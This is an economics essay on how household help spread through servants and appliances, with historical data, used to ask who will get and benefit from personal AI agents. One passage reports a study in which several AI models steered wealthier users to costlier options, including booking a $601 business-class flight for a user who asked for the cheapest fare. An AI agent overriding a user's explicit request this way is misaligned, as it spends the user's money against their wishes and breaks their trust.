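# What the mechanization of household labor suggests about the distribution of personal AI agents

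## Three ways of handing over household work, and a fourth

Household work is the cooking, cleaning, care, shopping and paperwork that keep a home running. For most of history, a family that wanted to do less of it had to hire someone, and few could afford to. During the twentieth century, machines took over much of the work and spread to almost every home in rich countries, while how much cleaning and care a family hired still depended on its income. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey 2008) quotes the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who wrote that by 1950 an American housewife could single-handedly give her family a standard of health and cleanliness that had taken three or four helpers in 1850.

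AI companies now sell another kind of help, software that runs errands using a person's passwords and money. As with earlier kinds of help, the questions are whether it will stay with the rich or reach everyone, and who will be better off once it spreads.

### What counts as household work

Economists call this work home production. Many still use Margaret Reid's 1934 definition: "those unpaid activities which are carried on, by and for the members" of a household, and which the household could replace with bought goods or paid services if its income, the market and its own inclinations allowed. In practice, the test is whether the household could pay an outsider to do the job. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, gives childcare as an example that qualifies, since many parents pay for it, and watching television as one that doesn't, since nobody pays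 a stranger to do it for them.

Reid also defined home production by what it excludes, writing that "No person can consume for another" (reprinted in the National Research Council's *Home Production*, 2005). Sleep and exercise are excluded because a person gets no benefit from having someone else do them.

The boundary of what counts as work is blurry. The Council's panel was willing to count changing diapers and helping with homework, since parents can hire people for both, but it warned that a hired carer is at some point a poor substitute for a parent. It also conceded that the boundary depends partly on social norms. Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objects to the test itself because counting unpaid work only where a market equivalent exists makes the market the standard for work done outside it, and some of that work is overlooked.

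That is a fair complaint about national accounts, but the test is still useful for studying who gets help, because a task can pass it even when almost nobody pays someone else to do it. Anyone could in principle hire a secretary to argue with the phone company, but very few people ever have. Cheaper help matters most for tasks like this, which households could pay someone to do but don't.

### A servant, a machine, a bought service

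The Council's panel describes the household as a small factory. A home-cooked meal needs food, a stove, and somebody's time for shopping, cooking and washing up, and a family can combine these in many ways. It can do everything itself, including growing the vegetables, or it can buy the ingredients and employ a cook. The choice depends on the family's tastes and skills, on prices, and on what its members could earn in the same hours, so people with high wages tend to pay others to do more of the work.

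Households have historically had three substitutes for their own time. A servant works in the family's place for a wage and can do whatever needs doing. A machine does one step of one job and leaves the rest. With a washing machine, someone still has to gather, load and fold the clothes, and notice that a child is out of socks. Households can also buy outsourced services, such as a weekly cleaner, a daycare place or a delivered dinner, by the hour or the task from people outside the home. As with a servant, a person does the work, but the household buys only part of that person's week and need not house or feed anyone.

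Even in theory, cheap household machines do not guarantee anyone more free time. In the simple model that Ramey sets out, their effect depends on how easily machines can replace a person's time, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper machines move a household's hours from home to paid work only if this elasticity is above one. At exactly one, the balance between the two does not change. Below one, it shifts toward the home, because the household wants more clean laundry and every load still takes some of someone's time.

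### What a personal AI agent does

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one person, using that person's accounts, data and money. An ordinary chatbot gives advice but leaves the user to act on it, which can take a lot of work, as a dispute over a hospital bill shows. According to Fox News, a man asked the hospital for an itemized bill with its billing codes and gave it to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Claude found duplicate charges, inpatient fees for a patient the hospital had never admitted, and charges for procedures that never took place. The man checked the findings with a second chatbot and wrote a six-page letter, and the hospital cut the bill by 83 percent, to $33,000. Moneywise describes what appears to be the same case, naming the man as Matt Rosenberg of New York and reporting that the bill fell from $195,000 to $37,000. It credits his financial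 literacy as well as the software.

Rosenberg knew to ask for the codes. He also requested them, cross-checked the bill and wrote the letter. With an agent, the user would only have to say "dispute this bill." The agent would request an itemized bill from the hospital, wait for it, compare the charges with Medicare's rates, draft the letter, show it to the user, send it once approved, and follow up until there was a new bill to pay or a refusal to report.

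Products already work this way on smaller sums. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes an agent called a dot that notices a television the user recently bought is now on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager and make purchases with the user's consent (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Many people want an approval step like this. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks and found that respondents often favored letting an agent do much of the work while they kept the final say.

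An agent cannot do physical housework such as cooking or cleaning. It can shop, fill in forms, schedule, compare and bargain, and it can take on some of the planning work of noticing what a home needs, finding options, deciding, and checking that someone did the job. These tasks take a modest share of the day. In US surveys from 1998 to 2001 that the National Research Council tabulates, married mothers spent 134 minutes a day on cooking, washing up, cleaning and laundry, and another 109 on childcare. Shopping, appointments and errands took 74 minutes, a third of that in travel. Dealings with government offices and financial services took less than a minute and a half.

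Minutes may be the wrong measure, however, since choosing health insurance takes an evening but a bad choice costs money all year. *LifeVal*, an OpenAI study (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could do no physical work, and to name the most they would have paid over a year for its help with each of up to 30 activities. Scaled up to the country, the answers came to about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 kinds of activity. The largest group was household activities and services, at $505 billion, which includes managing money and arranging home repairs.

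The total deserves little weight, because it comes from a company that sells such assistants and is based on valuations of a product that makes no mistakes. Respondents also priced each activity separately. The averages add up to roughly $6,360 a person per year, but nobody had to say whether they would pay that for the whole bundle. About $400 billion of the total is for education, volunteering, leisure and exercise, which Reid's test leaves out. Measuring willingness to pay also gives more weight to a rich person's wishes than a poor person's, which is awkward in a measure of who needs help. The ranking holds up despite these problems, and money and paperwork stand far higher in it than the few minutes they take up in a time diary would suggest.

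Real agents are also imperfect. In the same researchers' tests on personal tasks, models met only a third of the grading criteria that depended on facts in the user's past conversations, compared with 56 percent when the user supplied the facts with the task. A housekeeper who had worked for the user for ten years would know most of those facts without looking them up.

### Three meanings of distribution

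"Who gets AI agents?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ.

One is access, or who has the help at all. Access is usually shown with an adoption curve, which plots the share of households that own or use something over time. Where people buy help by the hour, income elasticity is often more informative. It is the percentage change in spending on something when income rises by 1 percent. If the income elasticity of spending on cleaners is 2, a household with 10 percent more income spends about 20 percent more on them. Anything above 1 means that the service takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) caution in *Agentic Inequality* that an agent may be on sale in a country but out of reach for people who cannot afford it, or who lack the language or digital skills to use it.

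Another meaning is how good the help is and how much of it a household has. A family with one maid and a family with a cook, a nurse and a butler both "had servants". Such differences are modest among washing machines, since a cheap one and an expensive one both produce clean shirts, but they may be large among agents. Sharp and colleagues list reasoning ability, speed, reliability, access to outside systems and behavioral disposition as separate ways one agent can be better than another, and they treat the number of agents a person can run at once as a separate advantage. Companies sell much of this by service tier, a subscription price level that determines which model the user gets and how much they can use it.

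Benefit, meaning who ends up better off, is the hardest to measure and the one that matters. For household machines, researchers have looked mainly at labor-force participation and time diaries. Labor-force participation is the share of a group that has paid work or is looking for it, and a rise among married women might suggest that machines had freed their time. A time diary records everything a person did in a day, usually in intervals of five to fifteen minutes. Diaries are more reliable than asking people for their usual hours because the entries for a day must add up to 24 hours. Ramey cites studies in which people's estimates of their weekly activities totaled between 187 and 250 hours, although a week has only 168.

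Even with equal access to agents, poor households could benefit more or less than rich ones. A basic agent could be worth more to a poor household than an excellent one is to a rich household that already has an accountant. Yang and colleagues point out that many low-income Americans pay for tax help to claim benefits, and that paperwork keeps eligible families from claiming them. But Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely most heavily on their agents, and so to suffer most when an agent works badly or the service goes down.

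### What the comparison is good for

The history of household work is useful because several kinds of help did overlapping work for rich and poor homes, over a period long enough to see the results. The price of a servant is a person's wage, which tends to rise as a country gets richer, while the price of a machine can fall.

An agent has something in common with both servants and appliances. Like a servant, it runs errands, uses discretion and has access to private papers. Its costs are more like a machine's, since no one has to give up an hour for each hour of help. When OpenAI extended dots to a cheaper subscription, the head of the project told Ortiz that more efficient models had made it possible. But the provider has to pay for the computing power each errand uses, whereas the maker of a washing machine doesn't pay to run it after the sale. Appliances are still the better guide to agents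 if the cost of supplying help decides who gets it, while servants are the better guide if the nature of the work does.

Yang and colleagues use appliances as a precedent, writing that these machines cut the time spent on housework and shifted that time to paid work and other activities. Ramey's diaries show a much smaller saving in the years when households got most of these machines.

An appliance is the wrong model for an agent in two respects. First, an agent can work against its owner, a risk that employers of servants faced but owners of refrigerators did not. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI models with access to the emails and profiles of invented users who all made the same request, and 8 of the models steered the wealthier users to more expensive options. In one run, a user who had asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago got a $601 business-class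 ticket when a $91 seat was on the list. Some of this steering may be harmless, since a richer traveler may well prefer the better seat, and the researchers accept that a price gap alone does not show that anyone lost out. It is harder to excuse when the user has asked for the cheapest option.

The more serious problem with the comparison is that washing machines don't compete with each other. One family's clean laundry takes nothing from the family next door. Some of an agent's work is similar, such as filling in a tax form correctly, but some of it is a contest. The extreme case is a positional good, something whose value depends on having more of it than others, such as a place at a selective school. If every family's agent writes a better application, the school still has the same number of places. Haggling is also partly a contest, because a better price for the buyer is a worse one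 for the seller.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, whose agents bought and sold their belongings on an internal marketplace. In some rounds, the researchers gave part of the group a weaker model without telling them. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was. The average gap was under $4 an item, though half of all items sold for $12 or less. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, which bears directly on who gains. The pilot was small, and its participants were volunteers at an AI company.

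## Servants: why help from another person stayed with the better-off

Hiring a servant meant paying another person's wage, so a family could afford one only if it earned many times what she did. Outram (2017), in *The Demand for Residential Domestic Service in the London of 1901*, compared the household budgets that thirteen writers published between 1888 and 1905. Most allotted 5 to 10 percent of a middle-class family's income to servants' wages. A family with one servant would therefore have earned ten to twenty times her cash wage, and it also had to feed and house her.

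Whether a family can hire a servant depends on the ratio of its income to the servant's wage, so general prosperity does little to spread this kind of help. If every wage in a country doubles, the family has twice as much money, but the servant costs twice as much. At any wage level, a servant who hired a full-time servant at her own rate of pay would have nothing left to live on.

### How many families could have one

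There were also too few servants for most families to have one of their own. *The Number of Servants, 1900-1940* (Stigler, 1946) counts about 1.5 million servants in the United States in 1900, or 94 for every 1,000 families. At most 9.4 percent of families could have had their own servant, and the share was lower because some families had more than one. Stigler thought his count was probably 10 or 20 percent too low, which would raise the maximum to between 10 and 12 percent. More families may have bought some help, since a fifth of the servants counted were laundresses, who could wash for several families in a week.

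Servants were much more common than average in some places because they moved to where people had more money. By 1870, one in five Chicago households employed domestic workers, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Domestic Work and Workers*.

Britain had about 192 servants per 1,000 families in 1901, roughly twice the American figure. Part of the gap arises because Stigler's British total includes coachmen and gardeners, while his American total leaves gardeners out. Most British servants worked in homes that employed only one or two, according to History & Policy's *Conditions in British domestic service* (2012), so help was not limited to a few grand houses. Still, at least four families in five had no servant.

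This ceiling doesn't apply to AI agents. The computing power that agents need can run short, but companies can build more of it.

### Inequality, race and the price of help

Stigler noticed that richer countries did not have more servants. Germany, France and Australia had at least as many servants per person as the United States. He suggested that inequality might matter more than average income, because a society with many rich and many poor families has both people who want servants and people who will take the job. He lacked the income data to test the idea.

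A table in *An American Dilemma* (Myrdal, 1944) comes close to a test by comparing white families with the same income in different parts of the United States in 1935-36. Among families with incomes of $1,000 to $1,249 a year, 57 percent in a sample of Southeastern villages paid for some household help, compared with 11 percent in villages of the Middle Atlantic and North Central states. In the big cities, the figures were 17 percent in Atlanta, 5 percent in Chicago and 3 percent in New York.

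Local custom may explain some of this, but the price of help also differed. In 1939 a full-time female servant earned an average of $248 a year in the South and $527 in the Northeast, according to Stigler's *The Wages and Hours of Servants* (1946). A family with an income of $1,125 would have spent 22 percent of it on that wage in the South and 47 percent in the Northeast. Southern families also got more help for their money. In the small cities and villages that Myrdal cites, more than two-thirds of Southern families with servants had them full-time, while half of the Northern families who had any help had it only part-time.

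Servants in the South were cheap to hire largely because of race. Employers in most other lines of work refused to hire Black women, which left them with little bargaining power. In 1940, 54 percent of Black women in the American labor force were servants, nearly five times the share among white women, as Stigler reports in *The Characteristics of Servants* (1946). Black women's share of female servants rose from 34 percent in 1900 to 45 percent in 1940.

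Stigler also estimated how servants' earnings varied between states, leaving out the largest cities. Earnings were about $1.58 a year lower for each additional percentage point of servants who were non-white. Non-white servants were 80 percent of the total in the South and 10 percent in the North Central states, which implies a gap of about $111 between the two regions. The actual gap was $112. The estimate comes from the same states, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. But servants in the two regions were equally likely to live in cities, so city living can't explain the gap.

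In Georgia, a white family of quite modest means could have a maid because discrimination had left her with few other ways to earn a living. Myrdal called this demand unstable, since any improvement in servants' working conditions might make them too expensive for such families. The comparison with AI agents fails here because an agent can get cheaper without anyone becoming poorer, while a servant gets cheaper relative to her employer's income only when she has worse options than her employer.

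### What families spent

The best evidence on who bought household help comes from a government survey of family spending in 1935-36, which Stigler analyzes in *Factors Affecting the Income of Servants* (1946).

| Family income | Families (millions) | Average spending on servants in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500 | 4.2 | $1 |
| $500–750 | 3.8 | $2 |
| $750–1,000 | 4.3 | $3 |
| $1,000–1,250 | 3.9 | $6 |
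| $1,250–1,500 | 2.9 | $9 |
| $1,500–1,750 | 2.3 | $12 |
| $1,750–2,000 | 1.9 | $16 |
| $2,000–2,500 | 2.5 | $24 |
| $2,500–3,000 | 1.3 | $40 |
| $3,000–4,000 | 1.2 | $74 |
| $4,000–5,000 | 0.4 | $121 |
| $5,000–10,000 | 0.5 | $225 |
| $10,000 and over | 0.3 | $728 |

The 2.6 percent of families with incomes above $5,000 a year accounted for 46 percent of the spending, while the roughly 42 percent with incomes below $1,000 accounted for about 4 percent.

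Spending on servants overstates how concentrated the help was, because rich families paid higher wages. Families earning $7,500 to $10,000 typically paid a full-time servant 70 to 200 percent more than families in the same city earning $2,500 to $3,000. Stigler estimated that families earning above $5,000 employed about a third of all servants. He couldn't tell how much of the extra pay bought a better servant and how much reflected generosity or ignorance of the going rate. Of these, only paying more for a better servant resembles paying for a higher service tier.

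Stigler put the income elasticity of demand for servants at about 2.0. If that holds at all income levels, a family whose income doubles spends four times as much on them. The table fits this well at the lower end, where families on $1,000 to $1,250 spent $6 and families on $2,000 to $2,500 spent $24. Families with twice that income, $4,000 to $5,000, spent $121, which is five times as much. Few other purchases responded so strongly to income. The elasticity for food was 0.45.

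He also estimated a wage elasticity of -2.3, meaning that a 1 percent rise in servants' wages reduced the number employed by 2.3 percent. A 10 percent rise would therefore reduce the number employed by about a fifth and total spending on servants by about 12 percent. Stigler's explanation is that the very rich kept servants at any wage, while each fall in wages led a new and larger group of families further down the income scale to hire them.

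The two numbers together show why economic growth did not put a servant in every home. If all incomes rise by 10 percent, including those of servants, higher family incomes raise the demand for servants by about 21 percent, and higher wages then cut it by about 20 percent. Families end up with roughly 3 percent fewer servants, a difference too small to distinguish from zero given how rough the estimates are.

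These estimates are rough. The wage elasticity comes from comparing servants per 1,000 families, servants' average earnings and average family income across 48 states in 1939. According to Stigler's *Appendices to "Domestic Servants in the United States, 1900-1940"* (1946), the equation has a multiple correlation of 0.51, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between states. Outside the South, the estimated effect of wages on the number of servants was about a quarter as large as in the South, and less certain. The earnings data also leave out room and board.

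The income elasticity is better supported, since the family budgets and the comparison of states give similar estimates. Stigler still warned that incomes were rising in 1935-36 and that families probably took a while to hire. The elasticity estimated from the budgets also fell to 1.36 between families with incomes of $4,000 to $5,000 and those with $5,000 to $10,000, apparently because families above a certain income already had most of the help they wanted.

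### Who went without

Average spending can't show how many families at a given income had no servant at all. To find out, Outram used a list that Parliament ordered in 1912, which gave the names and salaries of civil servants who had got their posts without a competitive examination between 1895 and 1905. Outram looked them up in the 1901 census, which recorded everyone in each household, including live-in servants. The sample included only heads of household in London, so they would all have had to pay much the same wages for a servant.

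Salary was not always a good guide to income. Major William Clive Hussey, an assistant bailiff of the royal parks, earned about £330 a year and kept nine servants, but an aunt had left him £7,000. Outram dropped Hussey and 14 others whose staffs were far too large for their pay. The remaining 492 households had salaries from £100 to £2,000, with a median salary of £300.

Of these, 228 had no live-in servant, 180 had one, 55 had two and 29 had three or more. The average number of live-in servants rose from well below one on salaries under £400 to nearly four on salaries above £1,000. Yet some households in every income range had none. They may still have paid a charwoman or a daily maid, whom the census would have listed at her own address.

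To separate the effect of income from that of family circumstances, Outram used an ordered probit model. It assumes that each household has an unobserved strength of demand for servants, *S\**. This is a weighted sum of the head's salary, age, marital status and district and the numbers of men, women and children at home, plus a normally distributed random term. The household has no servant if *S\** is below a threshold θ₁, one if it is between θ₁ and a higher threshold θ₂, two if it is between θ₂ and θ₃, and so on. Outram fitted the weights and thresholds to the data. Fitting the thresholds avoids assuming that a cook and a housemaid are worth twice as much as one maid-of-all-work.

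Income mattered most to how many servants a household had, followed by who else lived there. Households with married heads had more servants, while those with more adult men, boys aged 5 to 14 or girls aged 15 to 22 had fewer. Outram attributes this to older girls doing housework themselves, boys' school fees, and men's spending on things like tobacco and club memberships. At the average salary, the predicted number of servants ranged from 1.29 to 2.06 depending on family make-up.

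The directions of these effects are more believable than the model's predictions. For two of Outram's household types, the model gives an 8 percent and a 27 percent chance of having no servant on £100 a year, the lowest salary in the sample, and smaller chances on anything higher. These chances seem too low, given that 46 percent of households in the sample had no servant. Outram concludes that household manuals, such as Mrs Beeton's with its four servants on £1,000 a year, overstated real staffs by about one servant in the middle of the income range. If the model predicts too many servants, the manuals overstated staffs by more than that.

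Like London's civil servants, some leading professionals and large employers in the mill town of Rochdale had no live-in servant. Higgs found in *Domestic Servants and Households in Victorian England* (1983) that this was true of nearly a third of their households in 1871. Some had relatives who did the work. Families well below the middle class could take a girl from the workhouse and pay her almost nothing, so the wage ratio mattered at the bottom of the scale too.

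Many families who could have paid for help relied on a daughter instead, or preferred to spend the money on something else. Income alone may therefore be a poor guide to who will have a personal AI agent. Even at a low price, not every home will have one if some people have a relative who handles the paperwork or don't mind doing it themselves.

### Why live-in service declined

The number of American servants rose by about a third between 1900 and 1940, to 2.1 million, but the number of families more than doubled, so the ratio fell from 94 to 60 servants per 1,000 families. In Britain the ratio fell to 145 by 1931, and in Germany it halved from 145 in 1895 to 72 in 1933.

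The usual explanation is that women found better jobs, and they had reason to look for them. In a survey from around 1899, servants reported being on call for 13 hours a day, and their employers reported 12. In 1940 a quarter of women in domestic service still worked 60 hours a week or more, compared with 8 percent of all working women. The share of working women who were servants fell from 31 percent to 17 percent between 1900 and 1940. Immigrants' daughters avoided the work almost as much as other American-born white women did. In 1900, 38 percent of foreign-born white working women were servants or waitresses, compared with 22 percent of those born in America to foreign parents and 18 percent of those with American-born parents.

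Higgs objects that this explanation mostly restates that women's jobs changed and leaves out why the new ones were better. He adds that some of the "alternative" work may have been the same work, moved from the home to the factory.

In the United States, servants' cash wages rose by about 130 percent between 1899 and 1939, while weekly earnings in manufacturing rose by about 175 percent. If women had simply left service for better jobs, families should have had to pay much more to keep the servants who stayed. Stigler inferred that families had come to want servants less, though the early wage figures are poor, so this is suggestive at best. In nineteenth-century Britain, by contrast, servants' wages rose about twice as fast as those of women in factories, which looks much more like a shortage of willing servants.

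American families might have wanted fewer servants because the average family shrank from 4.6 people to 3.7 and bought more of what servants used to make. Bakeries used 15 percent of the country's wheat flour in 1899 and 43 percent in 1939, the output of canned vegetables per person rose fivefold, and the output of ready-made clothing more than tripled.

The supply of servants was shrinking at the same time. About 98,000 people a year arrived in the United States giving their occupation as servant between 1906 and 1910, compared with about 4,000 a year between 1936 and 1940. War and the Depression caused part of the drop, as did the country-by-country quotas of the 1920s, whose effects Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues (2019) study in *The Effects of Immigration on the Economy*. Black women moving north took many of the places that young immigrants had filled, although Myrdal notes that many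 white housewives in the North were prejudiced against hiring them.

Stigler thought that appliances clearly reduced the demand for servants, both by saving work and by making it less embarrassing for a housewife to do her own housework. The winner of a 1913 contest to promote washing machines listed $63 in wages to servants and washwomen among the savings from his machine.

The timing suggests that appliances were not the main cause, however. Most of the American decline came between 1910 and 1920, when the ratio fell from 93 to 61. Part of that fall came from a change in the census, because census takers in 1920 no longer had the emphatic instructions of 1910 to find out everyone's occupation, but Stigler still believed that most of the decline happened in that decade. Manufacturers sold only 70,000 washing machines in 1916, and neither these nor vacuum cleaners were in mass production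 until after the First World War. Over the next twenty years, as millions of homes bought them, the ratio barely moved. Machines may still have held it down, since rising incomes, the growth of cities and the increase in working wives should all have pushed it up. But many of the families who bought a washing machine in the 1920s had never had a servant to replace.

The Second World War opened other jobs to servants, and from 1939 to 1944 their number fell by about a fifth in the United States and by two-thirds in Britain. Bailey and Collins find that Black American women moved out of domestic service during the 1940s while service workers' pay rose sharply relative to that of other workers. They also find that this rise in relative pay did more than any other single factor to narrow the wage gap between Black and white women. The simple explanation that servants left for better jobs fits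 this period well, and their leaving made household help more expensive.

### Did service disappear?

In *Domestic Service and Class Relations in Britain, 1900-1950*, the historian Selina Todd argues that domestic service developed rather than declined, as the live-in housemaid of the 1900s gave way to the part-time cleaner of the 1950s. She notes that one in ten British households still employed domestic workers when she was writing.

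Counting only live-in maids makes it look as if servants had disappeared. In the United States in 1930, there were still 68 servants for every 1,000 families, but most servants went home at night, and only about 2 percent of families had one living in.

But a cleaner who comes once a week costs much less than a maid. Outram reports that employers in 1901 valued live-in servants mainly because they were always there. Daily help lacked that advantage, but a family could buy it by the morning or the task. If the 94 servants per 1,000 American families in 1900 had each worked one day a week for five different families, they could have reached 47 percent of families instead of 9.4 percent. Each family would have had a fifth of the help at about a fifth of the cost.

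Dividing up the week this way lets more people buy some help, but each hour still costs an hour of somebody else's wage. Part-time cleaning should allow the same number of workers to reach far more homes than live-in service did, yet by Todd's figure nine in ten British households still employed nobody, which suggests that the hourly price still matters a great deal.

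## Appliances: how machines spread from rich homes to most homes

In 1920 about 1 percent of American families had a mechanical refrigerator, 8 percent had a washing machine and 9 percent had a vacuum cleaner, according to econlife's *Technology and the Gender Gap* (2014). These machines were then about as rare as servants. By 1970 nearly every home had a refrigerator, and most had all three.

| Percentage of homes | US 1920 | US 1953 | US 1971 | US 2024 | England and Wales 1959 | Britain 1992–93 |
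|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 1 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 99 |
| Washing machine | 8 | 76 | 92 | 85 | 29 | 89 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 9 | 59 | 92 | – | 71 | – |
| Dishwasher | – | 3 | 27 | 75 | – | – |
| Microwave | – | – | – | 95 | – | – |

The 2024 figures come from a household survey by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. The 1953 and 1971 figures are less reliable, because pauluk (2004), a member of an electricians' forum, copied them from an old book without naming it. The 1959 figures come from *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy* (Scott and Pavlisa, 2025). The 1992–93 figures come from Radical Statistics and count people instead of homes.

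The share of homes with a washing machine probably did not fall after 1971. In the Middle Atlantic states, 71 percent of homes had one in 1980 and 72 percent in 2001 (EIA 2005), so the older national figure may be too high.

Most of these machines needed electricity, and a washing machine also needed water. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that in 1890 only 24 percent of American houses had running water, and the average household carried about 9,000 gallons a year by hand. Electric lighting had reached 35 percent of families by 1920. By 1940 about four homes in five had electricity, but nearly half still lacked full plumbing, meaning hot and cold piped water, a bath or shower, and a flush toilet.

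Later products generally spread faster. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 consumer durables, estimates how long a product takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual peak ownership. The estimate is 13.8 years for a product that had reached 5 percent of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that had done so in 1980. The microwave, which needs only a socket, went from about one in seven American homes in 1980 to about four in five in 1990. The dishwasher, by contrast, has taken 70 years to go from 3 to 75 percent of homes.

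### The income at which a family buys

Greenwood and colleagues build their model of appliance adoption on the fact that a household can't buy a fraction of a washing machine, though it can hire a cleaner for a couple of hours. Each household weighs life with the machine, after paying for it, against life without it, and can wait because it knows prices are falling. Paying the same price is a greater sacrifice for a poor household, so the rich buy first and the poor buy later, when the price is lower. Greenwood and colleagues note that if appliances could be bought in any amount, every household in a standard model would buy some immediately at any price, though perhaps only a tiny amount.

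A simpler version leaves out the waiting and assumes that a family buys a machine once its yearly income reaches some multiple of the price. If that multiple is 20, every family earning at least $2,000 a year buys a $100 machine. If the price falls to $50, families earning at least $1,000 buy one too.

How many families that adds depends on how incomes are distributed. A common approximation is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, so that most families are fairly close to the middle and a few are very rich. If *M* is the median income, *T* is the income at which families buy, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of income is 0.8, then

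share of families owning = 1 − Φ(ln(*T*/*M*) / 0.8)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations from its middle.

| Income needed to buy | All families owning | Richer half | Poorer half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 19% | 39% | 0% |
| The median | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Half the median | 81% | 100% | 61% |
| A quarter of the median | 96% | 100% | 92% |

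The first two halvings of the threshold each add 31 percentage points to ownership, and the third adds 15. If the price falls at a steady rate, ownership therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Most adoption curves have this S-shape, and it appears here even though no household copies its neighbors.

The gap in ownership between the richer and poorer halves of families grows before it shrinks, and it is widest when exactly half of families own the machine. So a large gap partway through is weak evidence that the poor will never catch up. But some products stop spreading at that point because their price stops falling.

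With appliances, unlike with servants, rising incomes have the same effect as falling prices. If every family's income doubles and the price of a refrigerator stays the same, the income needed to buy one halves relative to the median income.

Greenwood and colleagues assumed that households could not buy an appliance in whatever size they chose. That assumption fits AI agents less well than refrigerators, because a company can sell an agent by the month or by the errand, or offer a little use for free. Nearly everyone could therefore have some help from an agent quite early, and rich and poor would then differ in how much help they had.

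### Which gaps closed

In the 1930s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in large Southern cities, 16 percent of families with incomes of $750 to $1,000 had an electric refrigerator, compared with 68 percent of those with $5,000 to $7,500. For vacuum cleaners, the figures were 8 and 83 percent. Scott (2020), in *"Forced Selling", Domesticity, and the Diffusion of Washing-Machines in Inter-War America*, reports similarly strong effects of income on ownership of both appliances across the country.

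The EIA's 2024 survey shows how much of this remains:

| Household income | Refrigerator | Microwave | Washing machine | Dishwasher | Two or more refrigerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 99% | 87% | 55% | 40% | 13% |
| $10,000–15,000 | 99% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| $15,000–30,000 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 53% | 19% |
| $30,000–60,000 | 100% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 28% |
| $60,000–100,000 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 34% |
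| $100,000–200,000 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 91% | 46% |
| $200,000 and over | 100% | 98% | 96% | 96% | 55% |

The gap between rich and poor homes has closed for refrigerators and is small for microwaves. It is still large for dishwashers, and larger in use than in ownership. Among households that have a dishwasher, nearly 40 percent of those with incomes under $30,000 don't run it in a typical week, compared with 6 percent of those with incomes of $200,000 or more. Some of the lower-income households are probably tenants whose homes came with a dishwasher they never wanted. Others may be people who live alone and have few dishes to wash.

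The washing machine gap seems to have grown. Scott finds that in the 1930s ownership varied relatively little with income, whereas it now ranges from 55 to 96 percent across income groups. Washing machines did not spread from rich homes to poorer ones, because better-off families could already send their clothes to a laundress or a commercial laundry that did the whole job. A 1920s washing machine still needed someone to stand beside it and feed each garment through the wringer. A 1940 trade article estimated that a quarter of the women who sent their washing out "wouldn't have a washing machine as a gift". Salesmen found their best customers among blue-collar families who washed by hand.

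Something similar could happen with agents. A family with an accountant and a personal assistant has less paperwork left to hand over, so the keenest early users might be middle-income people who do all their own paperwork.

Washing machine ownership in Britain also remained unequal. Scott and Pavlisa found that the gap between the highest-income households and those below the median narrowed only from about 27 percentage points in 1969 to 24 in 1981. Over the same period, the share of homes with a refrigerator rose from 60 to 96 percent.

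### Prices, taxes and credit

In the United States, the wholesale price of a standard washing machine fell from about $80 in 1926 to $30 in 1939, and that of a vacuum cleaner fell from $18 to $10. Stigler warned that the machines had improved too much for an exact comparison. Most other prices also fell during the Depression, so the drop relative to incomes was smaller than it looks.

Lower prices appear to have kept washing machine sales up during the Depression. Americans bought 1.03 million washing machines in 1933, only 9 percent fewer than in 1929, while sales of vacuum cleaners fell by 60 percent. In 1930 a leading manufacturer had surprised the industry by cutting the price of one model from $99.50 to $79.50, and by 1933 the cheapest washers retailed for $30 to $40. Some of the demand came from middle-class families who could no longer afford commercial laundries.

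Much of the earlier price had covered the cost of selling. Door-to-door salesmen usually took 10 to 15 percent of the list price, and the shop needed a large margin as well. In 1937 a Sears executive told a marketing conference that the company could sell the equivalent of a $155 brand-name machine for $89.50, mainly by cutting the retailer's margin. Patents also helped keep prices high. Maytag, the largest manufacturer, led a licensing group that made 85 percent of the powered washers sold in 1922 and for a time enforced price-fixing agreements. The Supreme Court declared a key patent claim invalid in 1939.

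Few families paid the whole price at once. A vice-president of Hurley, another manufacturer, said in 1922 that 95 percent of its washing machine sales were on installments, and Scott puts Maytag's share in the 1920s at about 75 percent. Salesmen pointed out that the payments came to roughly the dollar a week that many families already paid a laundry. Installments lower the income threshold even if the price stays the same, because a family can pay from its weekly income instead of saving up first. An AI subscription also spreads out payments, but they continue for as long as the customer keeps the service.

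The postwar British government, by contrast, made appliances harder to buy. It wanted to hold down consumer spending to protect the pound, so from 1951 to 1958 it set the purchase tax on most household appliances at no less than 50 percent of the wholesale price. In 1959 a washing machine cost £120 to £174, or nine to thirteen weeks' pay for an average male manual worker, and credit rules often required him to pay half up front.

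Australians had about the same average income as the British that year, but 75 percent of their homes had a refrigerator, compared with 15 percent in England and Wales. Hot summers must explain some of this, and the gap in washing machines was much smaller, with 39 percent of homes in Australia and 29 percent in England and Wales owning one. But American officials who compared the countries at the time also put most of the blame on the taxes and credit rules. Vacuum cleaners, which were cheaper, were almost as common in England and Wales as in the United States.

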